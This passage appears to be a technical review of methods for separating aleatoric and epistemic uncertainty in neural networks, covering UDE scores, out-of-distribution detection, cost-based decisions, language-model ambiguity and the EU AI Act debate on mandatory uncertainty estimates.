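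By this measure the information-theoretic method is clearly better. In the June 2025 version, its averages over four datasets ranged from 0.409 to 0.460, depending on the uncertainty method, compared with 0.507 to 0.729 for Gaussian logits. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and collections of clothing pictures, wine chemistry measurements, and brain recordings of people imagining movements. Ensembles with Gaussian logits, the combination Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had recommended for classification in 2022, averaged 0.590.

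On ImageNet, an information-theoretic ensemble trained from scratch did better still:

UDE = (0.001 + 0.026 + 0.947 + 0.015) / 4 ≈ 0.25

Three of the four departures are tiny, but the aleatoric estimate changes almost perfectly in step with the amount of training data, which should not affect it. The epistemic estimate meets both of its conditions. Four moderate departures could just as easily average 0.25, so the separate terms are more useful than the score. De Jong and colleagues ran the ImageNet test only once, citing the small differences between runs on the larger of their other datasets.

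They also fine-tuned a model pretrained on other data. It scored 0.545, worse than the 0.332 for a model trained from scratch. This matters because fine-tuning is a common way to build a classifier, but the comparison doesn't show that pretraining caused the worse score, since the two models also differed in architecture and in the number of networks in the ensemble. Pretraining does complicate the test, because removing examples from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what the network learned earlier.

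### Ensembles or Flipout

In the text of the 2026 version, ensembles are described as the best uncertainty method, but in its results table Flipout has the lowest average UDE, 0.363 against 0.434 for ensembles. In June 2025 ensembles had the lower average, 0.409 against 0.437 for Flipout, but that difference was smaller than the 95% confidence intervals, which were almost 0.04 either way.

The correlations for the four datasets are the same in both versions. Putting them into the formula gives about 0.365 for Flipout and 0.390 for ensembles. Flipout does slightly better by this calculation, but the gap is too small to show which method is better.

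The two methods also have different faults. On CIFAR-10, Flipout's aleatoric estimate hardly changes when the training set shrinks (0.130), but it follows label noise poorly (0.585). De Jong and colleagues suggest that Flipout fails to predict aleatoric uncertainty on this dataset. An estimate that barely responds to anything tends to score well on orthogonality, and that score can offset poor consistency in the average.

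Even so, Flipout did far better than in 2022, when it ran without a prior and gave zero epistemic uncertainty for all five faces. The later study used a prior, a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions with standard deviations of 5 and 2. The prior may well explain the improvement, but neither study compared Flipout with and without one. The datasets also changed, and de Jong and colleagues trained Flipout for 500 passes over the data, five times as many as the other methods. The new split alone does not explain the improvement, because Flipout's epistemic estimate also followed the amount of data under Gaussian logits (0.848 on CIFAR-10).

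### How far the score can be trusted

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties in these datasets, so the error rate serves as a proxy. This assumes that all the extra errors are epistemic when the dataset shrinks and aleatoric when the labels are shuffled. The assumption about shuffled labels is doubtful. De Jong and colleagues accept that noise may make the boundary between classes harder to learn, but expect the effect to be small.

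Noisier data can also raise epistemic uncertainty. If someone estimates a quantity by averaging 100 measurements with a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error of the average is 0.01. If the noise variance rises to 4, the expected squared error rises to 0.04, so epistemic uncertainty has risen even though the number of measurements is the same. Shuffling labels should similarly increase a classifier's uncertainty about the underlying pattern. A good epistemic estimate would then rise somewhat, and UDE would count this as leakage.

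Even a tiny rise could bring a large penalty, because correlation ignores the size of a change. An epistemic estimate that rose linearly with the error rate would have a correlation of 1 whether it went from 0.010 to 0.012 or increased a hundredfold. De Jong and colleagues chose correlation because the two estimates need not be on the same scale. But an estimate that rises and then falls can have a low correlation and so look orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, the information-theoretic epistemic estimate rose with label noise but dropped when all the labels were random. De Jong and colleagues consider the drop appropriate, since there was no longer any pattern to learn. The shared limit would also produce a drop, because the aleatoric estimate was then near its maximum.

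The proof that the four conditions are sufficient for disentanglement also relies on the assumption that each estimate is a linear function of the two true uncertainties, such as u_e = a·U_e + b·U_a + c. If u_e doesn't respond to U_a, then b must be zero, and u_e depends only on U_e. Real estimates need not be linear. Suppose both uncertainties run from 0 to 1 and u_e = U_e × (1 − U_a). With clean labels, this estimate equals U_e. With nothing left to learn, it stays at zero whatever the noise. But when the noise is at its maximum, the estimate is zero however little the network has learned, which is the failure that Wimmer and colleagues described.

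An experiment could detect such an interaction by shrinking the training set at several levels of label noise, but the two manipulations change one thing at a time from a single starting point. The closest test uses the brain recordings, which are already noisy. On these, the information-theoretic ensemble's epistemic estimate still rose as the data shrank (0.976), but MC-DropConnect's fell (−0.893).

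Every correlation in UDE uses averages over a whole test set, so the score can't be used to judge estimates for single inputs, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. The average epistemic estimate could rise by the right amount even if most of the rise were on the wrong images. The ImageNet ensemble's nearly perfect epistemic scores are therefore compatible with the results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.78 or more between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for individual ImageNet images. Testing whether those correlations come from leakage would require changing the noise or the available training data for particular images and tracking the estimates for those images.

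## Acting on the reason a model is unsure

A deployed system has to act on one input at a time, and the cause of its uncertainty matters only if it changes the best action. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to ask a person or a better model, while high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to take a new picture or, if that is impossible, to decline to answer.

Some invented costs show what depends on the split. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, asking a person costs 2, taking another picture costs 1 and declining costs 3. The network gives two classes equal probability, both for the dark photograph and for the unfamiliar object. A person is wrong about the unfamiliar object 5% of the time but can only guess at the dark photograph. A brighter picture cuts the network's error rate on the dark scene to 5%, but another picture of the unfamiliar object doesn't help. The expected costs are:

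| Case | Answer now | Ask a person | Take another picture | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark photograph | 5 | 7 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar object | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |

Leakage can lead to the wrong action in either case, and both mistakes cost more than guessing. If every network predicts 50/50 for the unfamiliar object, the information-theoretic method attributes all the uncertainty to noise. The system then takes another picture, at a cost of 6 instead of 2.5. The Gaussian-logits method gives the dark photograph the highest possible epistemic estimate, so a system that refers such cases to a person does so at a cost of 7 instead of 1.5.

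Declining carries the same penalty whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, so a system that can only answer or decline doesn't need to separate the two. It should decline whenever the chance of an error is above 30%. De Jong and colleagues made the same point about medical AI in the 2024 version of their study. If a system wrongly flags an ambiguous scan as out-of-distribution, rejecting it may still be the right decision. They thought the Gaussian-logits epistemic estimate worked quite well for this purpose, despite its leakage.

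### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

A common test of an epistemic estimate is whether it is higher for out-of-distribution inputs. The usual score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input gets a higher estimate than a random in-distribution input. A score of 1 means the estimate separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, out-of-distribution inputs tend to get lower estimates. If the two types of uncertainty are cleanly separated, the epistemic estimate should score well above 0.5 and the aleatoric estimate close to 0.5.

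In *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) ran this test on a CycleGAN, a network that translates one type of brain MRI scan into another. It learns without matched pairs of scans by translating each image into the other type and back, then comparing the result with the original. The network outputs a mean and a variance, so the law of total variance gives the two estimates. After training it on MRI scans, they gave it brain CT scans and photographs of faces.

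| Method | CT scans: epistemic | CT scans: aleatoric | Faces: epistemic | Faces: aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Flipout | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

They concluded that epistemic uncertainty is the more reliable detector for most methods, and that aleatoric uncertainty fails for every method except Flipout. The scores only partly support this. MC-Dropout's aleatoric estimate was as good as its epistemic estimate on CT scans and better on faces. On faces, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was no better than chance, and MC-DropConnect's was far worse.

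The ensemble's aleatoric score of 0.14 also indicates a strong response to the CT scans, which got the lower estimate in 86% of pairs. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro rescaled the uncertainty values before analysing them, but do not specify whether they rescaled each dataset separately. Separate rescaling would have removed differences in the level of uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar images.

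De Jong and colleagues tested a subtler kind of unfamiliarity by leaving one class out of training, testing the network on all the classes, and repeating this for every class. For CIFAR-10 ensembles with Gaussian logits, the aleatoric estimate scored 0.679 at detecting the missing class and the epistemic estimate scored 0.709. Neither is a good detector, and the aleatoric estimate did almost as well as the epistemic one, which is designed for this task. With the information-theoretic method of separating the two, the aleatoric estimate averaged 0.002 to 0.068 higher than the epistemic estimate across the four datasets, for every uncertainty method. On the brain recordings, every score was close to 0.5.

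Because both splits and all four uncertainty methods gave similar results, de Jong and colleagues suspect that the network's internal representation is the cause. A network compresses its inputs, and may place an unfamiliar image among familiar ones. If it never trained on cats, it might place a cat between "dog" and "deer", where every copy of the network has learned to give uncertain predictions. De Jong and colleagues left this test out of the UDE score because the two estimates behaved similarly on it. The score therefore doesn't measure a weakness that all the methods share.

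The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the results. CT scans and faces look different from MRI scans overall, and their noise levels may differ too. A left-out class comes from the same collection as the training images, so its noise is probably similar. The tasks also differ, because a classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it knows, which can make an unfamiliar object look ambiguous, while the translator's variances have no such constraint. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro also give no margins of error, so some of the differences they report may be due to chance.

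The type of unfamiliarity can change which method works best. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained 17 methods on chemical measurements of white wines and used their epistemic estimates to detect red wines. The best methods scored 0.979, but measuring only the distance from the training data scored 0.982. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The best score, now from an ensemble, fell to 0.666, and one of the methods that had been best before fell to 0.534. A classifier trained to distinguish red from white still scored 0.954, so the measurements did contain enough information to tell them apart.

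### Newer tests of the split

In their main experiment, Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the true uncertainties. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated new target values from random functions with known noise, so they could work out which functions remained plausible given the training data. With three families of functions, four types of noise and two patterns of data coverage, this gave 312 regression tasks, each run ten times.

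They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra error to expect from the network's prediction, averaged over the plausible functions. With squared error, this is the variance of the functions' values plus the squared distance between their average and the prediction. Suppose the plausible values for an input are 4, 5 and 6, but the network predicts 8. The variance is 0.67 and the squared distance is 9, so the epistemic uncertainty is 9.67. But if five networks all predict 8, their disagreement is zero, so a system that relies on disagreement would not refer this case to anyone.

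Rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Most epistemic estimates followed the spread more closely than the full quantity, so they missed the prediction's bias.

The results also support de Jong and colleagues' objection to treating every correlation between the estimates as leakage. The true spread and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.36 for ensembles of neural networks and 0.50 for MC-Dropout, so by this standard there was little excess correlation. The excess was larger when the comparison used the full epistemic uncertainty, including bias, at 0.10 for ensembles and 0.24 for MC-Dropout. These are regression results, so they don't show how much leakage contributed to the much higher correlation on ImageNet.

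Wizgall and colleagues also constrained networks to preserve distances between inputs, to try to stop them from placing unrelated inputs close together. For four methods that rely on a single network's features, this raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to ensembles or MC-Dropout, so placing unrelated inputs close together may not be the main problem for those methods.

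Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline structures in medical images. They trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on lung CT scans, MRI scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina, with four or five expert outlines per image. They tested whether each estimate was best at its own task:

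- epistemic uncertainty at detecting out-of-distribution images
- aleatoric uncertainty at predicting where the experts disagreed
- total uncertainty at matching the network's actual error rate

For most models and tasks, the estimate that theory recommends did better than the alternative. Ensembles of five ordinary networks did best overall. These results are more encouraging than those for left-out classes, but they measure how useful the estimates are, so they are only indirect evidence about leakage. For models other than ensembles, how well a model detected out-of-distribution images depended partly on its aleatoric method, which is a sign of leakage.

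In every model with an epistemic component, the epistemic estimate was on average less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, even for out-of-distribution images. A system that acted on the larger estimate would therefore usually attribute its uncertainty to the data and seldom ask a person. Separate thresholds for the two estimates would avoid this, but someone would have to set them using data from the hospital or camera in question.

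A language model should likewise ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", and search or answer cautiously when a question is precise but concerns an obscure fact. Existing methods generate several clarified versions of a question, have the model answer each one, and use the differences between the answers to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows how the model's ignorance can distort this estimate. A model that doesn't know the answers may give the same guess for every version, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same question differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

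To test for leakage, they kept the clarified questions fixed and replaced the answering model with a smaller one from the same family. On a set of factual questions, the ROC-AUC for detecting ambiguity fell by up to 0.042, although the questions were just as ambiguous as before. The results on image questions and database queries were less consistent, and in one comparison the smaller model scored 0.031 higher.

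Their own method skips the answers, groups the clarified questions by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Over three benchmarks and three models from 2024 and 2025, this raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.609 to 0.633 and produced 4 to 26 times less text. The correlation with epistemic uncertainty, which had been as high as about 0.5, fell significantly in 62% of comparisons. Even at 0.633, the method ranks an ambiguous question below a clear one more than a third of the time.

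### Whether two categories are enough

Better estimates may not be enough if the two categories don't fit the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy of the sampled predictions, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data. These can all differ, for example when the training and test data come from different sources.

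They propose starting from the decision to be made and a loss that measures how bad each possible mistake would be. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action under the model's current probabilities. This equals the variance for squared error and the entropy for the logarithmic loss used to train many classifiers. The reducible part is how much new data should lower the expected loss, so it depends on which data one can get.

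The table of costs for the two photographs follows the same logic. It compares the actions directly, without first classifying the uncertainty, and could include any number of further actions. But someone has to know the error rate after each action. A model's own forecast of that rate may be wrong, and Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that real systems need approximations and checks against outside data.

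They attribute the leakage in the 2022 experiments to estimation error from limited data. For example, the average entropy of the sampled predictions only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with infinite data. Estimation error may explain some of the leakage in the information-theoretic method. It can't explain all of the leakage in the Gaussian-logits method, because some of that comes from the formula and would remain with unlimited data.

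A poor estimate can still be useful for a particular decision, such as which new examples to pay someone to label. A network learns little from labels for hopelessly ambiguous images. In the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, choosing examples by the information-theoretic epistemic estimate led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually better at forecasting how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. They suggest that the epistemic estimate works because it better reflects what the model will learn from the next few labels.

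### Should uncertainty estimates be mandatory?

In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), Valdenegro-Toro and Radina Stoykova, a legal researcher at Groningen, argue that models deployed in the real world should be required to include uncertainty estimation. They say this would help providers meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. For example, a chatbot could withhold an answer when its confidence was low, or log the answer for a person to check.

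The dilemma in Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova's title is about training computation. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts a general-purpose model in a stricter "systemic risk" class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training one network with 3 × 10²⁴ operations stays below this threshold, but training an ensemble of five takes 1.5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it if regulators count the ensemble as one model. A developer might then avoid a method that makes the model safer. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova ask whether such computation should be left out of the count. The problem is much smaller for MC-Dropout because its extra passes happen at prediction time, and the threshold applies to training.

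The EU amended the Act in 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requirements for high-risk uses such as education, employment and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes mainly provided more time. The postponement concerns high-risk systems, whereas the computing threshold is part of the rules for general-purpose models.

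Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova's case for mandatory uncertainty estimates hardly depends on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They use the distinction in only one paragraph, on the quality of training data. High epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reveal gaps in the data, and high aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to reveal bad labels, for which they cite Valdenegro-Toro's 2022 paper with Saromo Mori. But when de Jong and colleagues shuffled labels, the epistemic estimate from that paper's method for classifiers rose almost in step with the errors. A developer who trusted that estimate could collect more data when the problem was wrong labels.

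The rest of the argument uses overall confidence, although the paper's formula for uncertainty is the variance of the sampled predictions. This variance measures only the epistemic part, which can be zero for the dark photograph. A system would also have to check the averaged probability to detect that the answer is a guess.

In the 2026 version of their study, de Jong and colleagues warn against relying on separated estimates in high-stakes applications without testing them in the specific setting. This is compatible with the 2024 proposal, because a provider could report overall uncertainty for every answer but act on the suspected cause only after testing the separation. Overall uncertainty needs testing too because, as Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova acknowledge, a model can be confidently wrong, especially when its inputs change.

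Testing how well a model separates the two kinds of uncertainty takes a lot of computation. De Jong and colleagues' full procedure retrains a model 54 times, which means training 540 networks for an ensemble of ten. On CIFAR-10, they found that a single run with four dataset sizes and four levels of label noise came within about 0.05 of the full UDE score. They also showed that a developer can use the score to tune a model. In one network with MC-Dropout, the two uncertainties were best separated when dropout removed 60% of the units, but accuracy began to fall above 50%, so they suggested 50% as a compromise for that network.
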